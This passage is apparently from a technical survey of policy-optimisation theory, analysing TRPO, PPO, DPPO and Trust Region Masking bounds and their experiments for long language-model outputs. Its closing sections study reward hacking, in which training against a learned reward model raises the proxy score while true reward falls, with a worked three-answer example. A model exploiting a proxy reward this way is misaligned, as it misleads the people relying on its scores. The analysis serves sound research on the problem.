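The square root scales the step so that the approximate KL equals $\delta$. An iterative method finds $s$ without storing $F$, which would be very large for a neural network. A line search then shortens the step until the sampled surrogate improves and the sampled KL is within the limit. Without the line search, the algorithm occasionally took large steps that ruined the policy.

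The last change weakens the guarantee least in theory, because majorize-minimise doesn't need an exact maximum. But TRPO's line search checks the surrogate without the theorem's penalty, so passing it does not show that the return has improved.

### The size of TRPO's steps

Schulman and colleagues used $\delta = 0.01$ and a discount factor of 0.99. At that discount, the theorem can guarantee a gain only if the maximum KL is below about $1.3 \times 10^{-5}$. TRPO limits the average KL, which is never larger than the maximum, so a step that uses its full limit has a maximum KL at least 780 times the theorem's limit. A KL of 0.01 allows an action's probability to rise from 50% to 57%, while the theorem's limit allows a rise only to 50.25%. Using the tighter form of Pinsker's inequality in the theorem would reduce the factor of 780 to about 200.

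In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues tuned TRPO's limit separately for three simulated robots and chose values between 0.04 and 0.13. The largest is about 10,000 times the limit in the theorem.

These steps often worked in the original experiments, where TRPO learned to swim, hop and walk. The natural policy gradient, an older method that uses the same kind of update direction with a fixed penalty coefficient, never learned to hop or walk forwards. Schulman and colleagues say that TRPO "tends to give monotonic improvement" despite its approximations. However, their learning curves for these tasks average five runs, so the curves can rise steadily even when some updates in individual runs lower the return.

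### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO's updates are expensive and awkward to implement. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, removed the KL limit and changed the objective so that ordinary gradient ascent could optimise it. Let $\rho$ be the probability of the sampled action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let $\hat A$ be the action's estimated advantage. PPO maximises the average of

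$$\min\big(\rho \hat A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat A\big).$$

The clip function replaces any ratio above $1+\epsilon$ with $1+\epsilon$, and any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ with $1-\epsilon$. With a clip width $\epsilon$ of 0.2, the range is 0.8 to 1.2. The table shows the contribution of a single action:

| Advantage | Ratio | Unclipped term | PPO's term | If the ratio moves further from 1, PPO's term |
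|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | rises |
| +1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.2 | stays the same |
| +1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | falls |
| −1 | 0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | rises |
| −1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.8 | stays the same |
| −1 | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | falls |

When the probability ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, PPO's term is the same as the ordinary surrogate, which increases as a good action becomes more likely or a bad action becomes less likely. Once a good action's ratio rises above 1.2, or a bad action's ratio falls below 0.8, the term is flat and its gradient is zero.

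In the third and sixth rows, the ratio has left the range in the wrong direction, which can happen because all actions share the same network. The minimum is then the unclipped term, so the gradient still pushes the ratio back. When Wang, He and colleagues removed the minimum in *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019), PPO failed on all their simulated robot tasks.

### A lower bound on the surrogate, not on the return

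For each action, PPO takes the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms, so the result never exceeds the unclipped term. The clipped objective averages these minimums over actions and is therefore a lower bound on the surrogate. "Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" makes the stronger claim, in its introduction, that the clipped objective is a lower bound on the policy's performance. That doesn't follow, because the surrogate can be higher than the return.

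The caveat example again starts from a probability of 0.08, here with a clip width of 0.2. If the policy has one probability for both sentences, the clipped objective is highest at 0.096, where the ratio for adding a caveat reaches 1.2. On the scale of the return, the objective rises from 0.0832 to 0.0845, while the actual return falls to 0.0814. Every ratio is still within the clip range, so the clipped objective equals the surrogate and has the same error. Maximising PPO's objective exactly, with exact advantages, can therefore lower the return.

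### PPO with a KL penalty

The PPO paper also tests a version closer to the theorem, which subtracts $\beta$ times the average KL from the surrogate. After each update, the algorithm doubles $\beta$ if the measured KL is more than 1.5 times a target and halves it if the KL is less than the target divided by 1.5. This penalty measures KL from the latest rollout policy, whereas the usual RLHF penalty measures it from a fixed reference policy.

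The rule for $\beta$ is designed to give a convenient step size, so it doesn't restore the guarantee. PPO's objective is an average per step, and on that scale the theorem's coefficient is $4\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount $\gamma$ of 0.99 and a largest advantage $\varepsilon$ of 1, this is 396, while the largest fixed coefficient in the PPO paper's comparison was 10.

Schulman and colleagues ran each version on seven simulated robot tasks, three times per task. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1:

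| Objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, width 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, width 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, width 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, best of three targets | 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, best of four coefficients | 0.72 |

The score without clipping or a penalty is negative because of one task, in which the trained policy did much worse than a random one. The comparison supports restricting updates in some way. The gap between clipping and the KL penalties is smaller, and each score averages only 21 runs.

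### Does clipping keep the policy close?

Between 2018 and 2020, several studies measured what PPO and TRPO do during training. The studies used small networks and standard robot simulations, so their numbers are specific to that setting.

Wang and colleagues explain why clipping cannot keep the ratios within their range. Once an action's term is flat, it stops pushing the ratio outwards but doesn't pull it back. The gradient from other actions changes the same network and can move the ratio further out. Wang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently small gradient step will move a clipped ratio further out whenever the overall gradient points in a direction that does so. They found this condition in 25% to 45% of samples across their tasks. Optimisers with momentum make the problem worse because they keep applying earlier gradients.

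PPO's clipping also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the range. PPO takes many gradient steps on each batch. Every ratio is 1 at the first step, so, as Engstrom and colleagues point out, that step is identical to a step on the unclipped surrogate. If the learning rate is large, it can move the policy well outside the range before clipping has any effect.

Wang and colleagues used a clip width of 0.2 and ran each robot task with 10 random seeds. On three tasks, more than 30% of the ratios were outside the clipping range at the end of an update. The largest ratios exceeded 4 on almost all tasks, although the nominal limit was 1.2.

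Keeping the sampled actions' ratios within the clipping range does not limit the KL. Suppose three actions have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the batch contains only the first. An update could leave the first at 0.5 and change the others to 0.4998 and 0.0002. The sampled action's ratio is exactly 1, but the KL from the old policy to the new one is about 1.23. Wang and colleagues prove that the KL can grow without limit in this way when there are at least three actions. The result depends on PPO computing ratios only for sampled actions. If every action's ratio were at least 0.8, the KL could not exceed $-\log 0.8$, about 0.22.

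Engstrom and colleagues also found that PPO's largest ratios repeatedly broke the ratio limit, but its average KL stayed low. On a simulated humanoid, the average remained within the KL limit of 0.07 they had chosen for TRPO. Wang and colleagues saw the largest KL over sampled states grow during training. These findings are compatible because the average can stay small while the policy changes a great deal in a few states. TRPO's theorem depends on the maximum KL, so a low average is not enough to satisfy it.

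### Is clipping responsible for PPO's results?

Standard PPO code contains many details that have little to do with the clipped objective, such as rescaling rewards, lowering the learning rate over time and initialising the network in a particular way. Engstrom and colleagues trained PPO and TRPO with and without these details, and also trained a version of PPO without clipping. Each score below is an average over at least 80 trained agents:

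| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard code | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO without the extra details | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO without clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with the extra details | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |

The extra details mattered more than the choice between PPO and TRPO. They also changed how far the policy moved, even though the clipped objective stayed the same. PPO's average KL tended to rise throughout training without them, but with them it peaked about halfway through and then fell.

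Engstrom and colleagues see little difference between PPO with and without clipping. That is fair for Hopper and Humanoid, but on Walker2d the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap (3,157 to 3,426 with clipping and 2,701 to 3,024 without it).

Wang and colleagues disagree that clipping is dispensable. When they widened the clip range to 0.6 or removed clipping altogether, performance collapsed on all their robot tasks. But the two studies removed clipping under different conditions. Engstrom and colleagues searched for new settings for their unclipped version and chose policy learning rates 5 to 7.5 times smaller than those for standard PPO. Wang and colleagues' unclipped version was A2C, an older and simpler algorithm. A likely explanation is that updates have to stay small, and a low learning rate can largely ensure this without clipping.

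### Does the surrogate predict the return?

Keeping the policy close is useful only if the surrogate is accurate nearby. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) tested this in *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients* by comparing gradients from batches of about 2,000 steps, a standard size at the time, with a reference gradient from ten million steps on the humanoid task. The small-batch gradients correlated poorly with the reference, with correlations that were sometimes zero or negative. The estimates worsened during training, even though the agents continued to improve.

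The network that predicts returns for the advantage calculation was also inaccurate, with an error of about 50% on held-out data. Even so, agents trained without such a network received almost ten times less reward.

Ilyas and colleagues then measured the surrogate and the actual return along the direction of an update. Early in training, the two rose together, but later, steps that raised the surrogate often lowered the return. With far larger batches, TRPO's surrogate matched the return much more closely, which suggests that sampling error caused most of the mismatch. PPO's update directions still led to lower returns with the larger batches. The plots cover only selected points in training, so they show that updates can raise the surrogate while lowering the return, but not how often this happens.

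The batch size limits how far this finding applies to the original TRPO. Schulman and colleagues used at least 24 times as many steps per update in their robot experiments, which would have made their gradients less noisy.

### Why the methods still work

Most tasks are milder than the worst case in the proof, so an update that breaks the proof's conditions can still raise the return. Training can also recover from a bad update. In the caveat example, TRPO's next update brings the probability back from 0.124 to about 0.08 and regains the lost return. The update after that overshoots again, so the return oscillates near its best value. Averaging the learning curve over several runs could hide this oscillation entirely.

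There is a further theoretical reason to limit ratios, which does not go through KL. If the old policy gives some probability to every action, total variation at a state equals half the average distance of the ratio from 1:

$$\mathrm{TV}(s) = \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[\,|\rho - 1|\,\big].$$

Achiam's version of the improvement bound has a penalty on the average total variation, so keeping ratios near 1 limits the penalty. If every ratio stays between 0.8 and 1.2, total variation is at most 0.1. But at a discount of 0.99, the bound can guarantee a gain only if the average total variation is below about 0.005, which means the ratios must differ from 1 by less than about 0.01 on average. This argument supports clipping as a way to limit updates, but it gives no guarantee at the usual clip width of 0.2, even if every ratio stayed in range.

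A fixed clip width of 0.2 lets an action's probability rise from 50% to 60%, but only from 1% to 1.2%, so clipping can hold back the best action if it starts out rare. *Trust Region-Guided Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) brings clipping closer to TRPO's theory by setting each action's clip range from a KL limit. Under the paper's assumptions, the new policy has the same maximum KL as PPO's and a higher estimated value of TRPO's lower bound. This doesn't guarantee improvement, because the higher bound can still be below the old policy's return.

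Wang and colleagues proposed Truly PPO, which applies a KL penalty when the policy has moved too far and the action's term in the surrogate has improved. On Walker2d, it averaged 4,085 over the last 40% of training episodes, compared with 3,276 for PPO. They also proved monotone improvement for an idealised version that uses the maximum KL and TRPO's theoretical coefficient. They did this by showing that the same policy maximises this version and TRPO's penalised surrogate, so the guaranteed steps are as small as TRPO's. The proof does not cover the version they tested, which used KL at individual sampled states and a coefficient of 5.

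## What the bounds say for long language-model outputs

Without a discount, the penalty in TRPO's bound is infinite, because its denominator contains $(1-\gamma)^2$. Discounting would keep the penalty finite, but a language model's reward arrives only at the end of a response, so in long responses it would shrink to almost zero. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward that arrives after 1,000 tokens would count for about 0.004% of its value. But responses have a maximum length of $T$ tokens, and $T$ can play the role of $1/(1-\gamma)$ in the bound.

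### A bound based on length

Qi and colleagues start from the probability of a whole response, which is the product of its token probabilities. Let $\mu$ be the rollout policy, $R(y)$ the score of response $y$, and $\rho_t$ the new policy's probability for token $t$ divided by the rollout policy's. The exact change in return is

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}\rho_t - 1\Big)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\prod_{j>t}\rho_j\Big].$$

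The second step is plain algebra. For two tokens, $\rho_1\rho_2 - 1 = (\rho_1-1)\rho_2 + (\rho_2-1)$. The surrogate replaces the product over later tokens with 1, as if the old policy were going to write the rest of the response:

$$L'_\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mu}\Big[R(y)\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\rho_t-1)\Big].$$

The error at token $t$ depends on two quantities. The average size of $\rho_t - 1$ is twice the total variation at that token. The average gap between 1 and the later product is twice the total variation between the two policies' distributions over the rest of the response, which is at most $(T-t)$ times the largest total variation at any token. Multiplying the two and adding over tokens gives

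$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 2\xi\,T(T-1)\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}^2, \qquad \xi = \max_y |R(y)|.$$

The bound works reasonably well for short responses. In the caveat example, where each sentence counts as one step, $T = 2$ and $\xi = 10$. The penalty is 40 times the squared change in the caveat probability, while the surrogate's actual error is 12 times that square. If the old policy adds a caveat with probability 0.02, the bound guarantees an improvement when the new policy raises that probability to any value below 0.058. The return actually improves for any higher probability below 0.147.

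The longer the response, the smaller the policy change for which the bound can guarantee improvement. For a response of $T$ tokens, the surrogate is at most $2\xi T\,\mathrm{TV}_{\max}$, so the bound can certify a gain only if $\mathrm{TV}_{\max} < 1/(T-1)$. That limit is 0.01 for 100 tokens and 0.00024 for 4,096 tokens. Moving one token's probability from 50% to 50.024% is enough to reach the 4,096-token limit.

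A reward model's scores have an arbitrary zero point, so a developer can shift them to reduce $\xi$ to half the width of the score range. This shrinks the penalty but, like rescaling the rewards in TRPO's bound, does not change the limit on the size of the update.

### An average version that cannot certify a gain

Qi and colleagues also derive a bound that avoids the maximum over states. Let $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$ be the total variation added up over the tokens of a response and averaged over the old policy's responses. Then

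$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_\mu(\pi) - 4\xi\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}.$$

They call this form tighter for long responses, since its penalty doesn't grow with $T^2$. But its right-hand side can never be positive:

$$L'_\mu(\pi) \;\le\; \xi\sum_{t}\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[|\rho_t-1|\big] \;=\; 2\xi\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}},$$

$$L'_\mu(\pi) - 4\xi\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; -2\xi\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}} \;\le\; 0.$$

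The bound can therefore limit how far the return falls but can never show that it rises, and the policy that maximises the bound is the old one. The bound also adds nothing as a limit on losses, because a tighter or equal limit follows from a lemma in the same paper. The lemma shows that the total variation between the two policies' distributions over whole responses is at most $\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$, so the return can't fall by more than $2\xi\,\overline{\mathrm{TV}}$. Qi and colleagues combine their two bounds by taking the smaller penalty, but only the bound with the maximum can show that an update improves the return.

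### An error bound of 1,677 on a scale from 0 to 1

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the classical bound on the surrogate's error for rewards between 0 and 1, responses of $T = 4{,}096$ tokens and a KL divergence of at most $\delta = 10^{-4}$ at every token. The bound is $T(T-1)\delta$, or 1,677, although the return cannot change by more than 1.

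Much of this excess comes from one step in the proof. The error is a sum over token positions, and each term depends on how far the distribution of partial responses has shifted by that position. The classical proof adds up the largest total variation token by token, which gives a shift of 29 by the last token, even though total variation can't exceed 1. Li and colleagues replace this estimate with better ones:

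| How the proof limits the shift | Error bound from KL alone | Error bound from KL and TV |
|---|---|---|
| Adds TV over tokens, no cap (classical) | 1,677 | 839 |
| Adds TV over tokens, capped at 1 | 113.8 | 79.9 |
| Adds KL over tokens, then applies Pinsker's inequality | 35.0 | 24.7 |
| Uses the divergence between whole responses | 8.2 | 4.1 |

The third row improves on the second because KL adds up over tokens and Pinsker's inequality takes a square root, so the shift grows with the square root of the position and reaches only 0.45 at the last token. The last row needs the further assumption that the KL between the policies' distributions over whole responses is 0.01, though it could be as high as 0.41 if every token changed by the maximum. The right-hand column also assumes a total variation of at most 0.005 at any token and 0.05 over whole responses. Another version of the bound uses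 the average change at each position instead of the maximum, which helps when an update changes only a few positions.

The best value Li and colleagues report, 4.1, is four times the range of the reward, although they say their method gives the first non-vacuous improvement guarantee for long responses. They assume a total variation of 0.05 over whole responses, which limits the change in return to 0.05, so their value is about 80 times the largest possible change.

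Smaller updates do bring the bound into a useful range. The formula behind the 35.0 is $\tfrac43 T^{3/2}\delta$, which drops below 1 when $\delta$ is below about $2.9 \times 10^{-6}$. To certify a gain, though, the surrogate's predicted gain must exceed the error bound. Suppose an update is spread evenly over the response and changes no token's probability by a large factor. The deviations $\rho_t - 1$ are uncorrelated across tokens, so they partly cancel, and the surrogate's gain is at most about $\sqrt{T\delta/2}$. This exceeds the error bound only if

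$$\delta < \frac{9}{32\,T^2} \approx 1.7\times10^{-8} \quad\text{at } T = 4{,}096.$$

By the same calculation, the classical bound would require a KL below about $7 \times 10^{-12}$. The new bound allows a KL over 2,000 times larger, but still only for updates thousands of times smaller than the one in the paper's illustration.

### What masking adds to the guarantee

Trust Region Masking, the method the paper is named after, computes the KL at every token of each sampled response. If the KL at any token exceeds the threshold $\delta$, the algorithm drops the whole response from the gradient. Li and colleagues argue that dropping only those tokens isn't enough, because the two policies remain as far apart as before.

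Dropping whole responses doesn't bring the policies closer either. The paper's theorem therefore also requires the KL to be at most $\delta$ at every partial response the policy could produce, including those outside the sample. When this condition holds, the mask has nothing to remove. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the error bound doesn't apply if the condition fails, and they suggest using the share of accepted responses as a diagnostic, with a recommended minimum of 70%. But a single rejected response shows that the condition fails, so a 70% acceptance rate is not evidence that the guarantee holds.

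They also offer a version without the condition. Let $r$ be the share of rejected responses, $B$ a bound on the surrogate's error for accepted ones, and $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathrm{seq}}$ the total variation over whole responses. Then

$$J(\pi) - J(\mu) \;\ge\; L'_{\text{masked}} - B - r - \mathrm{TV}_{\mathrm{seq}}.$$

This bound cannot guarantee a gain. With rewards between 0 and 1, the reward from accepted responses can rise by at most $\mathrm{TV}_{\mathrm{seq}}$. That rise differs from $L'_{\text{masked}}$ by at most $B$, so $L'_{\text{masked}} \le B + \mathrm{TV}_{\mathrm{seq}}$, and the right-hand side of the bound is never above $-r$. The paper's guarantee is informative only for extremely small updates that satisfy the condition everywhere, and those updates need no masking.

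Masking may still make training more stable. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem, and tested it on the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. Training was less stable with PPO-style clipping than with no clipping. Masking kept training stable with a limit of either 0.05 on the maximum KL or 0.001 on the average KL per token. When these limits were doubled, neither was enough alone, but training was stable when both were applied.

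These thresholds are far outside the range of the theory. At a maximum KL of 0.05, the formula that uses only the maximum gives an error bound of about 2,600 for a 4,096-token response. An average KL of 0.001 per token adds up to 4.1 over the response, compared with 0.01 in the illustration.

Masking also discards long responses more often, because they have more tokens that could exceed the threshold. If one token in 10,000 exceeds it, a 4,096-token response is kept 66% of the time and a 16,384-token response only 19%. Variants proposed in the paper average the deviation over the response to reduce this bias.

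### Why clipping misjudges changes over a large vocabulary

Most language-model training relies on PPO's clipping, which stops rewarding a change once the sampled token's ratio leaves a fixed range. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method that has no network to predict returns, also uses this clipping. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and uses each response's reward minus the group average as the advantage of every token in that response. Qi and colleagues class GRPO as a variant of PPO because it keeps the clipped ratio and changes only how advantages are estimated.

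Total variation takes every token into account, but clipping looks only at the one that the policy happened to sample. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more, most of them very unlikely, so this single value can be badly misleading. Qi and colleagues compare a rare token that becomes more likely with a common token that becomes less likely:

| | Rare token | Common token |
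|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.81 |
| Change in probability | 0.0099 | 0.19 |
| PPO, clip width 0.2 | stops the update | allows it |
| Limit of 0.15 on the change in probability | allows it | stops the update |
| Limit of 0.2 on the change in probability | allows it | allows it |
| Limit of 0.05 on KL (sampled token against the rest) | allows it | stops the update |

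PPO stops the change that moves about 1% of the probability and allows the one that moves 19%. The last three rows show divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), the alternative that Qi and colleagues propose. DPPO stops an update if the update would push the ratio further from 1 and the policy has already moved too far at that token. To avoid storing probabilities for the whole vocabulary, DPPO treats all tokens except the sampled one as a single group when it estimates the divergence. This can underestimate the full divergence but never overestimates it.

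The table also qualifies the argument for DPPO. Qi and colleagues used a threshold of 0.2 in most of their large experiments with total variation, and that threshold allows the drop from 0.99 to 0.80. A limit of 0.2 on the change in probability lets the ratio differ from 1 by up to 0.2 divided by the token's old probability, so it permits every update that PPO permits at a clip width of 0.2. At this setting, DPPO loosens the limit that standard clipping places on less likely tokens but does not tighten it on common ones. The KL version with a threshold of 0.05 does both.

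### Differences between inference and training software

The theory assumes that the policy that generated the samples is known exactly. In practice, a fast program generates responses and another computes gradients. The two can assign different probabilities to the same token even with identical model parameters, a problem called the training-inference mismatch. Computers round after each addition, so adding numbers in a different order gives slightly different results, and the programs may also use different numerical precision.

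The differences are usually small, but they accumulate over a response. If each of 4,096 tokens is 0.1% more likely under one program, the whole response is 60 times more likely. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many sub-networks, can also produce large differences at a single token, because a tiny rounding difference may select another sub-network. Li and colleagues describe a token whose probability is 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. Delays widen the gap further when they leave the generating program using older parameters.

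If the generating and training programs compute different token probabilities, the samples are off-policy even before the first gradient step, meaning that they come from a different policy than the one being trained. Suppose the training program gives a token a probability of 0.9 and the generating program gave it 0.001, so the ratio is 900. PPO doesn't clip a high ratio when the advantage is negative, so a rounding difference can produce a huge gradient for a bad response.

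Qi and colleagues tested the effect by training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should approach 100% training accuracy. They used four gradient steps per batch. Two methods without a trust region collapsed as the mismatch grew, while DPPO reached nearly perfect accuracy.

Training stability also depended on the reference point for the ratios. Many open-source systems recompute the old policy's probabilities with the training software and measure ratios from those. A method that did this collapsed, and DPPO collapsed too when Qi and colleagues made the same change to it. This fits the theory, in which $\mu$ has to be the policy that generated the samples. They also report that skipping the recomputation saves about 25% of training compute.

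In a search for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse, it was enough to block updates on worse-than-average responses where a token's probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates were of this kind. A threshold of 0.8 didn't prevent the collapse. The test covers one small model on one set of problems, but it suggests that a few large drops in probability can cause much of the damage, and an average over all tokens could easily hide them.

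### DPPO in larger experiments

Qi and colleagues next compared DPPO with GRPO and CISPO, a method that limits the weight of each token's gradient without blocking any updates. They ran five configurations of Qwen3 models with 8 or 30 billion parameters on about 13,000 mathematics problems, with responses of up to 16,384 tokens. DPPO learned faster than GRPO and finished with a higher score in all five. GRPO collapsed in one configuration and CISPO in another. Tracking the 20 most likely tokens instead of only the sampled one made little difference to DPPO.

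A separate experiment supports the idea that clipping holds back rare tokens. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, removing the clip limits for tokens with a probability below 0.1 made training noticeably faster. In another run, the tokens GRPO clipped most often included numbers and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus", which often mark steps in an argument. Removing only the lower limit sped up early learning, but performance later dropped as the policy's outputs became less varied. Removing only the upper limit gave little benefit, and removing both worked best.

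The improvement theorem still does not cover DPPO. For 16,384 tokens, the length-based bound can guarantee an improvement only if the maximum total variation is below about 0.00006. DPPO's threshold of 0.2 is more than 3,000 times larger and applies only to sampled tokens.

### A general family of clipping rules

*Generalized Proximal Policy Optimization*, from October 2026, treats these methods as one family, in which a developer chooses a divergence and a way to estimate it from the sampled token. Its theorem extends TRPO's bound to a broad class of divergences, including KL, chi-squared and Hellinger distance, which compares the square roots of probabilities. But the theorem keeps the discounted form, so its penalty is still infinite when $\gamma = 1$.

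The experiments are more informative. They cover four divergences and three estimators, again with Qwen3-8B-Base. The first estimator uses only the sampled token's ratio, as PPO does. The "atomic" estimator multiplies that value by the token's old probability, and the "binary" estimator compares the token with all others combined. Training lasted 400 steps on mathematics and 600 on code. Each cell below gives the average score on four mathematics benchmarks, then on four coding benchmarks:

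| Divergence | Ratio only | Atomic | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 27.7 / 52.4 (GRPO) | 36.3 / 54.9 | 39.0 / 53.8 (DPPO) |
| Chi-squared | 27.7 / 52.4 | 40.5 / 57.2 | 34.8 / 54.8 |
| Hellinger | 31.8 / 54.4 | 36.9 / 58.1 | 35.4 / 55.9 |
| KL | 34.6 / 54.3 | 41.5 / 59.7 | 37.2 / 55.9 |

The untrained model scored 8.2 on mathematics and 28.3 on code. KL with the atomic estimator scored highest on both, about 50% above GRPO on mathematics and 14% above it on code. The paper attributes the differences to the shape of each divergence and the quality of each estimate.

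Looser limits could explain much of the same pattern. The experiments use one threshold per divergence for all three estimators. Multiplying by a probability makes the estimate smaller, so the atomic version always allows larger changes than the ratio-only version. Even a small loosening seems to matter. In the ratio-only column, total variation allows ratios from 0.8 to 1.2 and has a mathematics average of 27.7, while KL allows 0.8 to about 1.25 and has an average of 34.6. A fair test would tune the threshold separately for each estimator.

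The ranking of the best methods is also uncertain. For total variation, the atomic and binary estimates are both proportional to the change in the sampled token's probability, so the two rules differ at most in their effective threshold. Yet their mathematics scores differ by 2.7 points, more than the 1.0 point between the top two scores in the table, which has no error bars.

### The reward is still taken as given

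Like TRPO's theorem, the bounds for long responses assume that the reward is correct. Most of the experiments use mathematics or coding problems with checkable answers, so a higher training reward usually means more correct solutions. In RLHF, a more effective optimiser can exploit the proxy reward's errors faster.

Qi and colleagues also ran DPPO and GRPO against a learned reward model, starting from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 150 steps the proxy reward was 51.3 with DPPO and 36.7 with GRPO, and after 450 steps it was 70.3 and 45.2. They also tested the models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which another language model judges the responses. The length-corrected win rates were 59.4% for the initial model, 80.9% for the DPPO model and 77.1% for the GRPO model.

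Those results come from step 150. Qi and colleagues chose that checkpoint because later ones scored lower on AlpacaEval despite their higher proxy reward, a pattern they describe as reward hacking. Choosing a checkpoint by its benchmark score makes the reported result somewhat optimistic.

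## What the guarantee says when the reward is learned

In RLHF, the improvement proofs apply only to the proxy reward. Extending them to the true reward requires one more term, which measures how the reward model's error changes as the policy changes.

### The true-gain identity

Write $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ for a policy's expected proxy reward and $J_r(\pi)$ for its expected true reward. The reward error is $e = \hat r - r$, so $J_r(\pi) = J_{\hat r}(\pi) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[e]$ for every policy. Subtracting this equation for the old policy $\pi$ from the same equation for the new policy $\pi'$ gives

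$$J_r(\pi') - J_r(\pi) = \big[J_{\hat r}(\pi') - J_{\hat r}(\pi)\big] - \big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e]\big].$$

The gain in true reward equals the gain in proxy reward minus the rise in expected reward error. This equality holds exactly for any two policies, regardless of how far apart they are or which algorithm produced them.

Reward model error matters only through the change in its average from the old policy to the new one. If a reward model scores every response to a prompt 5 points too high, the excess appears in both averages and cancels. The arbitrary zero point of the scores is therefore harmless, even if it differs from prompt to prompt. The damage comes from errors that differ between responses to the same prompt, because training can move probability towards the overrated responses. If training moves probability away from them, the true gain is larger than the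 proxy gain.

The identity also shows how to extend the minorizer argument. Let $\hat M(\pi' \mid \pi_k)$ be a minorizer of the proxy return at the current policy $\pi_k$. Let $B(\pi' \mid \pi_k)$ be a function that is never smaller than the rise in expected error and is zero when $\pi' = \pi_k$. Then

$$J_r(\pi') \;\ge\; \hat M(\pi' \mid \pi_k) - B(\pi' \mid \pi_k) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_k}[e].$$

At $\pi' = \pi_k$ the right-hand side equals $J_r(\pi_k)$, so it is a minorizer of the true return. The developer doesn't know the last term, but it is the same for every candidate policy, so it doesn't affect which one maximizes the bound. The hard part is finding a $B$ that is valid and still small enough to leave some of the proxy gain.

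### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the reward model is exactly right about the two common ones but badly overrates the rare one:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Proxy reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.500 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| B | 0.499 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Each update maximises the expected proxy reward minus the KL divergence from the current policy, with a coefficient of 1. The solution has a closed form, which appears in Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. It multiplies each answer's probability by $\exp(\hat r)$ and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Three updates from the reference policy give:

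| Updates | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Proxy reward | True reward | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 0.001 | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.445 | 0.543 | 0.012 | 0.540 | 0.504 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 0.351 | 0.522 | 0.127 | 0.835 | 0.454 | 1.144 |
| 3 | 0.130 | 0.236 | 0.634 | 2.096 | 0.194 | 5.706 |

The proxy reward rises at every update, as the theory guarantees. Each answer is a single action, so the surrogate objective is exact, and the calculation involves no sampling. The fall in true reward therefore comes entirely from the reward model.

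In the first update, the proxy reward rises by 0.037 and the expected error by 0.033, so the true reward rises by 0.004. In the second, the proxy reward rises by 0.295 but the expected error rises by 0.345, so the true reward falls by 0.050. In the third, the proxy reward rises by 1.260 and the expected error by 1.520, so the true reward falls by 0.260.

The reward model's mean squared error is only 0.009 on the reference policy's answers, so the model would look accurate if tested on them. After three updates, the error on the new policy's answers is about 630 times larger, although the reward model has not changed.

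### Bounded error and total variation

The simplest candidate for $B$ assumes that the error has a limited spread. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the largest and smallest error among responses to the same prompt. Then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[e] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[e] \;\le\; \Delta \cdot \mathrm{TV}(\pi',\pi),$$

where TV compares the policies' distributions over whole responses. To prove this, subtract the smallest error $a$ from every error, which leaves the difference between the averages unchanged. That difference is then the sum of $(\pi'(y)-\pi(y))(e(y)-a)$ over responses. Responses that become less likely contribute zero or less. The others contribute at most $\Delta$ times their total increase in probability, and that total is the definition of TV.

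The bound on reward error is first order in $\mathrm{TV}$, so halving the step halves the bound. TRPO's bound on the surrogate's error shrinks with $\mathrm{TV}^2$, so a small enough step makes that error negligible beside the gain. A smaller step doesn't do the same for reward error, because the proxy gain also shrinks in proportion to the step.

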